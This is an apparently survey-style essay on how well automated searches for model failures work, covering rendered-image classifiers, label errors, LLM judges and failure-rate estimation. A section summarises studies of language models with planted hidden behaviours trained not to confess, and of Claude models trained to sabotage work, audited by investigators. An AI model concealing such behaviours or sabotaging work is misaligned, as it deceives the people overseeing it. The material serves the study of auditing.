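AlexNet's final average probability of 2.3% is barely above the 1.8% that a classifier would give each label if it guessed evenly among 55. With an average that low, at most two of the 55 objects can have ended with a probability above 50%, so a few very bad objects can't explain the result.

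The starting figures for the same classifier differ by four or five points, before any search. They probably come from a small number of random pictures. If so, a gap of that size elsewhere in the table means little. The gaps after 500 steps are much larger. Part of the recurrent network's lead may come from using more pictures per step, but that doesn't affect whether the failures are real.

These were also the objects that the classifier recognised most confidently in each class. It is striking that it does so badly on some views of even these objects, but the figures don't measure its performance on a typical lamp or piano.

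Whether the failures are real errors depends on whether the pictures' labels are still correct. Shu and colleagues report no check that people would still label the permitted pictures correctly, and some of their results suggest that one was needed. Barrels and bowls were among the easier classes to defeat, which they attribute to the generic round shape both have when seen from below. A person who saw only a round shape might not say "barrel" either. Aeroplanes, which have distinctive features from every angle, were harder to defeat. Some permitted pictures may also have been too dark for anyone to label, because the sun's strength could go down to zero and the second light could stand behind the object.

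Shu and colleagues also examined versions of ResNet34 trained on fewer pictures of each object.

| Training pictures per object | Recurrent network, 200 steps | Gaussian process, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.8% | 49.8% |
| 5 | 57.4% | 43.1% |
| 2 | 35.1% | 22.2% |
| 1 | 18.9% | 10.9% |

They take this to confirm that less training data makes a classifier easier to defeat. But they give no scores from before the search for the versions trained on less data, which were presumably worse on ordinary pictures too. After 200 steps, the recurrent network had lowered the fully trained classifier's score only from 69% to 64%, so the same short search seems unlikely to account for most of the fall to 18.9%.

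Shu and colleagues' experiment with a planted weakness is more informative, because they knew where the failures should be. They trained a ResNet34 only on views from within 30 degrees above or below the horizontal, instead of the usual 90, so its training data included no views from the top or bottom. The examiner could still change all nine settings, including the lights. For one object, a can, they plotted 100 random pictures and 100 pictures from a 250-step examination, with similar pictures close together. The misclassified pictures formed two large groups, one of views from above and one of views from below.

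The examiner had no information about the gap, so this is decent evidence that its failures reflect a real weakness in the classifier. But the gap was easy to find. If the camera's elevation varies evenly over its range, two-thirds of random views fall outside what the classifier saw in training, so a handful of random queries would have exposed the gap. A narrower gap, say between 70 and 75 degrees, would have been a harder test of the search. The result also rests on a plot of a single object, judged by eye.

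### Hidden behaviours in language models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of this kind for language models. It planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. One copy flatters its users, another pushes back against the regulation of AI, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to the behaviour, which made 56 models in all. This second stage was necessary because many models confessed without it, on about 51% of test prompts for those trained on documents and about 9% for those trained on conversations. The stronger of the two methods reduced both figures to 1 or 2%.

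The examiner, called the investigator, is another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It chats with the examined model, follows up on anything suspicious, and finishes with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model then decides whether any guess is right. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, a helper model writes many openings, and the examined model continues them as plain text rather than replying as an assistant.

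Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the examined model. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours may be easier to find than behaviours that arise by themselves, since narrow training tends to leave readable traces inside a model. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often an investigator would find a flaw that nobody planted.

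The benchmark's success rates don't measure how many of the investigator's reports are true, because a run with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts as a full success. Every model in the benchmark also has something planted in it, so the investigator is never tested on a model where it should report finding nothing. Some guesses scored as wrong may be correct, because Llama had quirks of its own that the researchers didn't remove.

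The experiments show how false leads arise. One tool alters the examined model's internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers. The altered models' answers often included false confessions of misbehaviour, which the investigator then pursued. The investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

Another tool supplied summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program whose standard scenarios are mostly about high-stakes sabotage. The investigator identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in only 37 with the summaries. In half of the runs in which it read the summaries, it used its questions to test ideas taken from them, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised on its own. The summaries did help with some other behaviours, such as a tendency to defer to users, which the investigator detected in 41 runs, up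 from 17.

An investigator can also find a real behaviour and describe it wrongly. One model had a planted tendency to become more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. Such a report would mislead an engineer who wants to fix the model nearly as much as a false one.

A smaller experiment did include clean models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two without that training. A human auditor, who didn't know which was which, had two hours and the results of about 2,100 automated test conversations. The auditor identified all five correctly, with more than 97% confidence for each saboteur.

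The automated report alone exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. Individual conversations contained clear examples of sabotage by the other two, and the summaries of those conversations nearly always flagged them. These examples didn't stand out in the overall summary or the average scores because there were many cases of milder, erratic misbehaviour, which the clean models showed too. The auditor found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

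All three sabotaging models acted openly and had not been trained to hide the sabotage. Five models are also too few to estimate how often such an audit would wrongly flag a clean one. The auditor put the chance of sabotage below 50% for the two clean models but didn't fully clear them, partly because one had given a false report while acting as a monitor.

### Why failure sets attract wrong labels

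Outside such experiments, the correct answer is usually whatever label the dataset supplies. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (Qi and Wang, 2026) examines how this affects a failure set. The study tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open vision-language model. A program used existing annotations of photographs to generate 2.5 million pairs of yes/no questions, such as whether the picture shows a white drape and whether it shows a purple one. A pair counted as a failure if the model's answer to either question disagreed with the stored label. This is mining rather than adaptive search, since it runs the model on a large pool and keeps the failures. The model failed on 22.2% of the pairs.

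One of the two researchers then compared 100 failures with the photographs, 20 for each of five types of question. The model was clearly wrong in 45, the stored label was wrong in 37, and 18 were ambiguous. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the share of wrong labels is wide, from 28% to 47%. Questions about colours and other attributes had the most wrong labels, 10 in 20 failures, while counting and negation had 5 each.

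This can happen even in a good dataset. Suppose a pool contains 10,000 yes/no questions, 3% of which have the wrong label, and the model answers 5% incorrectly, at the same rate whether or not the label is right.

| | Model's answer is right | Model's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label is right (9,700) | 9,215 scored as correct | 485 real failures |
| Label is wrong (300) | 285 false failures | 15 scored as correct |

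In this invented example, with numbers chosen to match the share in the audit, 285 of the 770 failures (37%) are false. A wrong label turns almost every right answer into a failure, while a correctly labeled question becomes a failure only when the model answers it incorrectly. Keeping only the failures therefore collects nearly all the bad labels in the pool.

If $m$ is the share of wrong labels and $e$ is the model's error rate, then

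$$\text{share of false failures} = \frac{m(1-e)}{m(1-e) + (1-m)\,e}$$

With the same labels, 11% of the failures are false for a weaker model that errs on 20% of the questions, and 75% are false for a better model that errs on 1%. A dataset that was good enough for finding an older model's failures can therefore be nearly useless for finding its successor's.

Qi and Wang's own data also show wrong labels concentrated among the failures. They also drew pairs at random, whether or not the model had failed on them, and the same researcher answered the questions without seeing the labels. The researcher's answers disagreed with the stored labels on 17% of the 920 pairs where both answers were clear. In the audit of failures, also excluding ambiguous cases, the stored label was wrong in 37 of 82, or 45%.

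An adaptive examiner could make this worse. Mining collects only the false failures already in the pool, but an examiner rewarded for each failure has an incentive to return to places where the labels or the marking are unreliable, because a false failure earns the same reward as a real one. Rendered pictures reduce the risk of wrong labels, since the program that draws each object also supplies its label. But some rendered pictures still have no clear answer, and a search can seek those out too.

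### Other models as a filter

Qi and Wang filtered the failures they found using three large models from different companies as judges: Claude Sonnet 5, Seed2.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each judge received the photograph and one question at a time, and answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain". It saw neither the stored label nor the examined model's answer, so it couldn't copy either one. The filter kept a pair only if, for both questions, at least two judges gave the same answer as the label.

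On the 100 failures from the audit, the filter worked like this:

| Researcher's verdict | Failures | Kept | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| Wrong label | 37 | 1 | 36 |
| Ambiguous | 18 | 4 | 14 |
| All | 100 | 35 | 65 |

The filter's precision, the share of the kept failures that are real, is 30 out of 35, or 85.7%. Its recall, the share of the real failures that it keeps, is 30 out of 45, or 66.7%. The filter is very good at removing wrong labels, but it also removes a third of the real failures.

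The third of real failures that the filter discards is probably not a random sample. In 12 of the 15 cases, the judges' majority contradicted a label that the researcher considered correct, so at least two large models also got the question wrong. Many of these were probably hard questions on which current models make the same mistakes. If so, the filtered set understates the weaknesses that the examined model shares with its judges.

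The 85.7% may also be somewhat too high, because Qi and Wang calibrated the filter on these same 100 failures. An earlier version of the filter, with an older third judge, had a precision of 80% and a recall of 71%. After filtering, the researcher checked 100 of the pairs intended for training. Each pair came with two written answers based on the labels, and 10 of the 200 answers stated something false. Half of the false answers were about counting, where the labels came from photo captions.

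The filter kept 33% of the 45,430 failures it checked and marked 58% as label disagreements. Not all of these labels were wrong. In the audit, only 35 of the 57 failures marked this way had a wrong label, and the rest were model errors or ambiguous cases.

A filter that takes fewer resources would use the examined model's confidence, on the theory that its confidence is highest when the label is wrong. Qi and Wang tried this, but it wasn't good enough. Given one failure with a wrong label and one with a correct label, the model's confidence would rank them correctly about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

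One researcher did all the human labelling, so the whole assessment depends on that person's judgement. In the later labelling of random pairs, the researcher saw 200 questions twice and gave the same answer to 194. This shows consistency, but the researcher could have made the same mistakes both times. Adding a second labeller would have been an easy improvement. Wrong labels do the most harm if the model is retrained on the failures, because it then learns to contradict the picture.

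Even failures that pass the filter may disappear when the instruction changes. During mining, Qi and Wang told the model to answer with one word, yes or no. When they later told it to answer only from what is visible in the image, it got 150 of 1,500 filtered failures right. On the questions that changed, the model had typically favoured the wrong answer only mildly, by roughly 62% to 38%. They did not run a controlled comparison, but they think the new instruction is the most likely cause. The original answers were still wrong, but an engineer would probably not want to treat them the same as failures that persist under any wording.

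### How well automatic judges agree with people

The trained questioner of Jain and colleagues has no stored labels to check answers against, so the failures it reports depend on the model that acts as judge. The researchers collected five human judgements for each item in two samples. People agreed with the judge about whether a question was valid for 80% of 2,000 questions, and about whether an answer was a failure for 75% of 1,200 answers. Jain and colleagues call this strong agreement.

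The 80% agreement on validity is less impressive than it looks, because the judge accepted about 83% of the trained questioner's questions. Two people who each called 83% of questions valid at random would agree 72% of the time, so if the checked sample had a similar mix, 80% is not far above chance. The judge's verdicts on failures split almost evenly, so random agreement would be about 50%, and the 75% agreement is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

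The judge and the online crowd workers still disagreed on one verdict in four. If all the disagreements went in the same direction, the reported failure rate of 48% could be off by up to 25 points. They are unlikely to be that one-sided, and some must be the workers' mistakes. The comparison between questioners is more reliable than the rate, because a judge that is too strict would probably be too strict with all of them. Jain and colleagues say their human study confirms that the gains from training are real.

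Some doubt remains because training made the questions harder, and hard questions are also harder to mark. For example, the trained questioner asked for the traffic light immediately to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. A judge that misreads such a description could mark a right answer wrong, which would raise the questioner's reward. The final judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was not used to train the questioner in the main experiment, which gives some protection. Separate agreement figures for early and late questions would settle the matter better than a single overall figure.

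### From simulated pictures to photographs

Shu and colleagues trained their classifiers on pictures from the same kind of renderer that the examiner used. The failures therefore occur on the kind of picture the classifiers were built for, but they are not direct evidence about a classifier trained on photographs, which are what most users of an examiner care about.

In 2022, Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues, in *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, set out what has to be true for simulated failures to be informative. Their examined programs decide whether two pictures show the same person. The condition, slightly simplified, is

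$$P\big(|L_{\text{simulated}} - L_{\text{real}}| < \varepsilon\big) > \theta$$

Here $L_{\text{simulated}}$ is the loss on a simulated picture, and $L_{\text{real}}$ is the loss on a real picture with the corresponding pose, lighting and so on. Since $\varepsilon$ is small and $\theta$ is large, the two losses must nearly always be close. Ruiz and colleagues call this a moderately strong assumption.

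Average performance gives some support to the view that the reported failures are real errors. One of the tested programs was right on 99.1% of a standard test of real face photographs, and on 99 of 100 random simulated faces. Liu and colleagues made a more careful comparison for body poses. They erased the people from real videos with known poses, filled in the background, and rendered simulated people in the same poses and similar clothes. Where an object had partly hidden a person, they added a similar object. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and true joint positions.

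| Examined program | Real images | Simulated copies |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 96.9 mm | 93.9 mm |
| PARE | 82.0 mm | 79.6 mm |
| PARE, also trained on images from this collection | 74.5 mm | 75.8 mm |

The differences are at most 3 millimetres, and Liu and colleagues found similarly small differences on a collection of extreme dance poses. This is good evidence that using rendered images does not in itself cause the programs to make errors.

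Equal averages don't establish the condition above, because a program could have the same average error on the real images and the copies while failing on different poses in each. The simulated people in the comparison also stood in front of real backgrounds, while the examiner's main search for poses used a body of average shape against a plain white background.

A search is also designed to move away from the average. When Ruiz and colleagues searched for faces that their program would get wrong, its accuracy fell from 99% to 36%. The search could change 30 settings for the shape and colouring of the face, each within two standard deviations of the average. If these settings vary independently in the population, a face with all 30 at their limits is twice as far from the average face as a typical person's. The failing faces often had long noses, tucked jaws, very pale or dark skin, or a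 left side that didn't match the right. Real people have these features, though perhaps not in the combinations that the search found.

Ruiz and colleagues also created a weakness on purpose, this time by leaving some real photographs out of the training data. They trained one network without pictures of heads turned far to one side, a second without heads turned far to the other side, and a third on all the pictures. Then, for each of 25 simulated faces, they used the networks to compare a frontal view with a turned view. The networks return a similarity score. For the program in the search experiment, a score of about 0.3 was enough to count as the same person.

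| Photographs missing from training | Drop in similarity, full profile on the missing side | Drop in similarity, full profile on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Heads turned to one side | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Heads turned to the opposite side | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Compared with the network trained on all the photographs, each network's performance dropped most on the side it had never seen. The match isn't perfect, since one of them also dropped a good deal on the side it had seen, but a gap in real training data clearly showed up in the results on simulated faces.

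The experiment goes from a known weakness on photographs to failures in simulation, but a user of an examiner has to reason from simulated failures to real weaknesses. A simulator might reveal every real weakness and also produce many failures that no photograph would cause. The researchers also turned the heads step by step in this experiment instead of searching for failures. When they did search, the failing faces they found were all simulated, and they report no test of similar real faces.

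Liu and colleagues came closest to such a test. After the examiner had found poses on which SPIN and PARE failed, they looked for photographs of professional dancers in very similar poses. The programs made errors with a similar pattern on those photographs, which makes it hard to dismiss all the failures as artefacts of rendering. But Liu and colleagues show only two groups of examples, chosen by hand. They don't say how many of the failures had a match among the photographs, or how many of the matching photographs the programs got right. The dancers also performed in front of a white background, much like the one in the examiner's pictures, so a match in a street scene would have been stronger evidence. The researchers' collection included 40,000 photographs of extreme poses with known joint positions, which was most of what they needed to count how often a failure on a simulated pose was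 matched by a failure on a similar real one.

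## What does a failure set show about the model, and what does it not show?

If the labels in a failure set are right, the pictures are clear and the model still gets them wrong, the set proves that the model can fail and provides examples. An engineer deciding what to do about these failures will also want to know how often they will happen in ordinary use and what causes them, but the set alone doesn't settle either question.

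### From the examiner's failure rate to the ordinary one

A model usually fails a far larger share of an examiner's tests than of the inputs it meets in ordinary use. Suppose an examiner draws half its tests from a region that makes up 0.1% of ordinary use, such as objects seen from directly below, and the other half from everything else. The model fails on 40% of the inputs in that region and never fails outside it.

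- The examiner sees failures in 0.5 × 40% = 20% of its tests.
- Ordinary use produces failures in 0.001 × 40% = 0.04% of cases.

The examiner's figure is 500 times the ordinary one, although both are correct for the inputs they describe. A method called importance weighting converts one into the other. It multiplies each failure by the input's probability in ordinary use, divided by its probability under the examiner:

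$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,c_t$$

Here $\hat P$ is the estimated failure rate in ordinary use and $n$ is the number of tests. The probability of input $x_t$ is $p(x_t)$ in ordinary use and $q(x_t)$ under the examiner, and $c_t$ is 1 if the model failed on that input and 0 otherwise. In the example, an input from the region has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. In 1,000 tests the examiner finds about 200 failures, which together count as 0.4 of a failure. Dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 0.04%.

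The formula's one condition is that the examiner must have some chance of choosing every input that can occur in ordinary use and that the model can fail on. Suppose the model also fails on 10% of the inputs in a second region, which makes up 1% of ordinary use, and the examiner never tests it. The true failure rate is then 0.14%, but the estimate stays at 0.04% however many tests the examiner runs.

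A very small chance meets the condition but makes the estimate unreliable. If the examiner visits the second region once in a million tests, each failure there has a weight of 10,000. Nearly every estimate will include no such failure and be too low, and the rare estimate that includes one will be much too high. One remedy is to draw a tenth of the tests at random from ordinary use. Every input then has at least a tenth of its ordinary probability of being tested, so no weight can exceed 10.

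The examiners described so far fit the formula to different degrees. The recurrent network of Shu and colleagues outputs a probability for every setting, so $q$ is known at each step. The Gaussian process always picks the condition with the highest upper confidence bound, so every other condition has zero probability at that step and the queries can't be reweighted. The larger obstacle for both is that $p$ is unknown. Nobody has measured how often people see a lamp from below in glaring light, and without that number we can't turn a failure set into a failure rate.

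### Learning where to look from weaker versions

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) used importance weighting in a setting where $p$ was known. They tested agents, which are programs that act step by step in an environment. In the Driving domain, the agent steers a simulated car, and a failure is any collision with a wall. In the Humanoid domain, the agent has to keep a simulated human body standing, and a failure is a fall. Each episode, or run, begins from a starting condition, which is the shape of the track or the pose of the body. The researchers had defined how often each starting condition comes up, so they could sample from $p$ as much as they liked.

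The agents rarely failed, which made their failures hard to study. A typical Humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes after training on fewer than 300,000. Running it for as many episodes as it had trained on would produce two or three falls, too few to learn a pattern from. Each episode also results in only a pass or a fail, which provides little information to guide a search.

Earlier versions of the same agent fail much more often, and their failures are already on record from training. Uesato and colleagues used those records to train a neural network that takes a starting condition and the agent's stage of training and predicts the probability of failure. They explain why this can work with an idealised case:

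$$f(x, \theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

The probability of failure, $f$, is the difficulty of the starting condition, $g(x)$, times the weakness of that version of the agent, $h(\theta)$. If the final version is a thousand times more reliable than an early one, $h$ is a thousand times smaller, but the hardest tracks are still the hardest. The network can therefore badly misestimate how often the final agent fails and still identify the right tests.

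To find a failure, their examiner draws 1,000 tracks (or 10,000 poses) at random, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats this until the agent fails. To estimate a failure rate, it needs a wider spread of tests. The variance of the weighted estimate depends on the sum of $p(x)^2 f(x)/q(x)$ over all starting conditions, which is smallest when

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

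The examiner draws a starting condition $x$ from ordinary use and runs it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the predicted probability of failure. It runs one in ten of the starting conditions with a predicted failure probability of 1%, and one in a hundred of those with a predicted probability of 0.01%. Discarding the rest wastes little compute, because a prediction takes far less than an episode.

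| Median number of episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, at random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with predictions | 5 | 33 |
| Median saving over five agents | 198 times | 3,100 times |

The savings in time are smaller because the predictor takes time to train. With training included, the search was 27 times faster than random testing in Driving and 61 times faster in Humanoid.

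Estimating the failure rate took many more episodes than finding a failure. In Humanoid, 33 episodes were typically enough to find a fall, but the method needed 15,000 to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. Random testing needed 510,000 for the same estimate. In Driving, the method needed 750 episodes to reach that accuracy, and random testing needed 11,000.

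The method relies on old and new versions failing in related ways, and Uesato and colleagues say it is insufficient if the failures look nothing alike. Suppose early versions of a driving agent crashed on sharp bends, but the final one crashes only on a certain gentle curve. The predictor gives that curve a failure probability near zero, so the search rarely tries it and the estimated failure rate will usually be too low.

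A cruder method in the same experiments shows how this can happen. It re-ran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, beginning with the most recent. It found no failures for one of the five Humanoid agents, although that agent could still fall. In Driving, fewer than 20 of the old failures were on tracks that could occur in the test, and the final agents drove all of those tracks without failing. The predictor still found a failure in Driving within about five episodes, so it had evidently learned something more general about which tracks are hard.

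Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the estimate from the random tests whenever they find at least several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. They also checked their estimates against 5 million random episodes in Driving and 20 million in Humanoid. That is good evidence for these two cases, but a tester who could run that many random episodes wouldn't need the method.

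### When the search finds nothing

If 3,000 inputs drawn at random from ordinary use produce no failure, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. With a rate of exactly 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row would be

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

and with any higher rate it would be smaller still. This is what a bound of 0.1% at 95% confidence means. In general, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of tests.

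Such a bound is reliable, but establishing it for rare failures takes many random tests. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the same rule, the company would need about 300 million miles without a crash to be 95% confident that the crash rate is low enough. They also show that too few random tests can make an agent look safer than it is. They compared 50 versions of a Humanoid agent from different points in its training. After 500,000 random episodes in total, 36 versions had never fallen. In a longer check, with 160,000 episodes for each version, all but two fell at least once.

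An adaptive search that finds nothing gives no bound of this kind. Suppose a classifier fails only when the camera is between 70 and 75 degrees above the object, and the permitted range is from 90 degrees below to 90 above. About 3% of evenly spread views fall in that band, so 100 random views would have a 94% chance of including at least one. If early queries show that the model's confidence drops in dim light, an adaptive examiner may spend all 3,000 of its queries on dim scenes seen from the front. Its chance of missing the band depends on how the loss varies over the whole search space, which the tester doesn't know.

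A tester can at least find out whether the search is capable of finding failures that are known to exist. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, built such a test for adversarial attacks, the searches that make very small changes to an image. They applied it to published defenses, which are classifiers designed to resist attacks. A paper that proposes a defense usually reports that an attack failed to break it, and the reader can't tell whether the classifier is strong or the attack is weak. For each image, the test works like this:

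1. Keep the whole classifier except its last layer.
2. Make many slightly changed copies of the image. Some lie well inside the limit on permitted changes and others lie exactly on it.
3. Train a new last layer to give the inner copies one label and the copies on the limit another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the rebuilt classifier, starting from the unchanged image.

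The rebuilt classifier gives the copies on the limit a different label from the original image, so they are now failures that the attack can reach. An attack passes if it finds a failure for at least 95% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues also try random changes, with about as many queries as the attack uses, to check that the planted failures aren't too easy to find.

In a test of whether attacks could find planted failures, the evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defenses failed. Stronger attacks have since broken all 13 defenses. In one case, the original attack found the planted failures for only 4% of the images because a bug let part of the classifier change during the attack. With the bug fixed and more steps, the attack found them for every image, and the defended classifier's accuracy under attack dropped from the published 60% to 1% or less.

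Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, since two flawed evaluations passed. In one, random changes alone succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. In the other, the attack worked, but the researchers had aimed it at the label the classifier predicted instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. A search can also fail the test and still find real failures, as four attacks broke a defense despite scoring below 95%. A low score therefore matters mainly when the search has found no failures.

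A deliberate gap in a classifier's training data, like the camera angles that Shu and colleagues left out, could serve the same purpose for an examiner. Finding no failures in 500 steps would mean much more if the same examiner had found a five-degree gap in a similar classifier's training data within 500 steps.

A failure set also depends on how much searching the examiner does. If Shu and colleagues had stopped their recurrent network after 100 steps instead of 500, they would have missed AlexNet's weaknesses almost entirely. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) found that the measured robustness of language models, and the models' ranking, changed with the type of search and the computation spent on it.

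### Shared weaknesses and a model's own

A failure found in one model may be common to many. Jain and colleagues trained their questioners against three vision-language models with roughly three, seven and eight billion weights. They sorted the questions by the skill needed to answer them and compared the failure rates. Some skills were hard for all three models, and others mainly for the two smaller ones.

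| Skill | Questioner | 3B model | 7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising signs | 3B | 57.5% | 49.2% | 49.9% |
| Recognising signs | 7B | 60.2% | 49.6% | 60.6% |
| Telling what is next to what | 3B | 51.4% | 46.3% | 16.4% |
| Telling what is next to what | 7B | 50.5% | 50.0% | 16.3% |
| Recognising parts of a user interface | 3B | 56.6% | 60.9% | 23.5% |
| Recognising parts of a user interface | 7B | 54.9% | 52.4% | 50.0% |

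Both questioners lead to the same conclusion about signs and adjacent objects, but not about user interfaces. There, the smaller questioner's results suggest that the 8B model has largely overcome the weakness, while the larger questioner still found questions that the 8B model got wrong half the time. The apparent difference between the examined models was therefore at least partly due to the smaller questioner's limits. Some of the change could also be due to chance. If a skill had only 25 questions, for example, its failure rate would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and these skills are the extremes of a long list, where large chance errors are more likely.

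Jain and colleagues reasonably infer that size alone does not remove the weaknesses the three models share. But all three belong to the Qwen family, so these weaknesses may come from similar training data or design, and another company's model might not have them. The 8B model is also from a newer generation than the other two, so its better results on adjacent objects may be due more to newer training methods than to one billion extra weights.

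One model's failure set doesn't allow a fair comparison between models, because it contains only questions that model got wrong. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, and their mistakes are independent. If a tester collects the first model's failures and gives them to both models, the first scores 0% and the second scores 90%. If the tester had started with the second model's failures, the scores would be reversed, even though the models are equally good.

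Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect with 18 language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used one model at a time to filter the easy questions out of existing test sets, rather than running an adaptive search. The filter trains many simple classifiers on that model's internal representation of the questions, removes the questions that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats this on what remains.

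Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model. In one of the test sets, MNLI, a model must classify whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Guessing would score about 33%.

Filtering hurt the model used as the filter most. When Phang and colleagues ranked the models on a test filtered with one of them, that model typically fell several places and never rose. They had trained the ranked copy and the filtering copy separately from the same starting weights, so a test built against one model can also be unfair to its close relatives.

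The order of the other models was unstable too, especially with strong filters. Part of the reason is that the scores on the hardest tests lie so close together that a few questions can move a model several places. (The filter also tends to keep questions on which human labellers disagreed.)

Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to make a given model fail. In the two rounds written against a model called RoBERTa-Large, most models did about as well as guessing, while RoBERTa-Large itself did markedly worse than guessing. The researchers had only a few such datasets to examine, so they don't draw a firm conclusion. They advise evaluating many models and not judging a test's difficulty by the model it was built against.

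Several methods can make a comparison fairer, but all have drawbacks. Running a new examination on each model avoids favouring any of them in advance, but the search may work better on one model than on another. Pooling equal numbers of failures from every model spreads the disadvantage, but it requires many more searches, and a model added later still has an advantage. Building the test against an outside model, as Sivakumar and colleagues did, works only if that model isn't closely related to some of the models being compared.

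Where ordinary use is well defined, comparing estimated failure rates is better than comparing scores on a failure set, because all the models are then measured on the same distribution. Uesato and colleagues did this with their 50 Humanoid versions. Random testing couldn't distinguish between the 36 that had never fallen. Using the weighted estimates, they Identified a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen by random testing.

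### Fine-tuning as a diagnosis

A model may fail on objects seen from below because its training data contained few such views, or because something in its design keeps it from using them. The failures can look identical in both cases. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposes distinguishing these causes by training the model briefly on a few of its failures, then testing it on other failures of the same kind and on the original test set.

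They distinguish three outcomes. If the model now does well on both tests, its original training data probably had a gap. If neither score changes, the weakness probably lies in the model itself. If the score on the original test drops, the new examples conflict in some way with the old ones, and the result is harder to interpret.

Their main examples use the same sentence-pair task as MNLI, with changes that had made models fail. These are the results for ESIM, one of the two models they tried on it:

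| Change to the sentence pairs | Performance gap after fine-tuning | Original test |
|---|---|---|
| Adding "and true is true" to the second sentence | More than 90% closed with 100 examples | Stays high |
| Adding "and false is not true" to the second sentence | More than 90% closed with 100 examples | Stays high |
| Spelling mistakes | Little improvement | Unchanged |
| Questions that need arithmetic | Closed completely with 100 examples | Drops substantially |

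A hundred examples are less than 0.03% of the original training data, so the failures caused by the two added phrases were very easy to fix. The spelling mistakes seem to be a deeper problem, because a version of the model that processed individual letters did no better.

The arithmetic result is suspicious, since no model learns arithmetic from 100 sentence pairs. Liu, Schwartz and Smith found that three simple rules correctly answered more than 80% of these questions. For example, 35% of the questions had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and for 95% of those the right answer was "neither". The model probably learned shortcuts like this one, which then made it less accurate on ordinary sentences.

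Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) showed in *Diversify Your Datasets* that shortcuts can mislead the diagnosis even when the results look good. They fine-tuned BERT, a stronger language model, on their own arithmetic questions. After about 10,000 examples it did well on new questions of the same kind, which points to a gap in the training data by the reasoning of Liu, Schwartz and Smith. But when they trained it only on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299, its accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples and seemed to have stopped improving. They suggest that the model had mostly memorised which number is larger in particular pairs.

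The model did better on a point of grammar. Rozen and colleagues tested whether it understood that "I baked him a cake" means the same as "I baked a cake for him". What it learned carried over to verbs it hadn't seen in this construction, but carried over less well from simple sentences to complicated ones. So a diagnosis of this kind needs test failures that differ from the training failures in some controlled way. If a classifier fails on objects seen from below, a tester might fine-tune it on chairs and test it on lamps, or fine-tune it on one range of angles and test it on another.

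*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) also reports the third outcome. After fine-tuning on 100 to 300 altered examples, a model that answers questions about tables improved on the altered questions and got worse on the original ones.

Vision-language models allow a finer diagnosis because they have separate parts for processing the image and producing the answer. A researcher can train one part, keep the other frozen and see which helps. *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025) did this with simple perception tasks. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by more than 60 points, and training the language part alone gave most of the gain. The frozen vision part must therefore have been passing on much of the information needed, and the language part had not been using it. *Position* (2025) argues the opposite, that vision is the bottleneck. In its experiments on a different set of perception tasks, training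 that left out the vision part soon stopped helping. Since the tasks differ, both papers may well be right, and "perception" is too broad a name for a single weakness.

The most convincing use of the method so far is *Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which tested five open models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. No model solved more than 6% of the puzzles from pictures, even when it could see the board again after every few moves. A failure set would make the models look much alike. But the researchers also gave them the same boards as text and asked simpler questions about the boards, such as where an object is or what one move would do.

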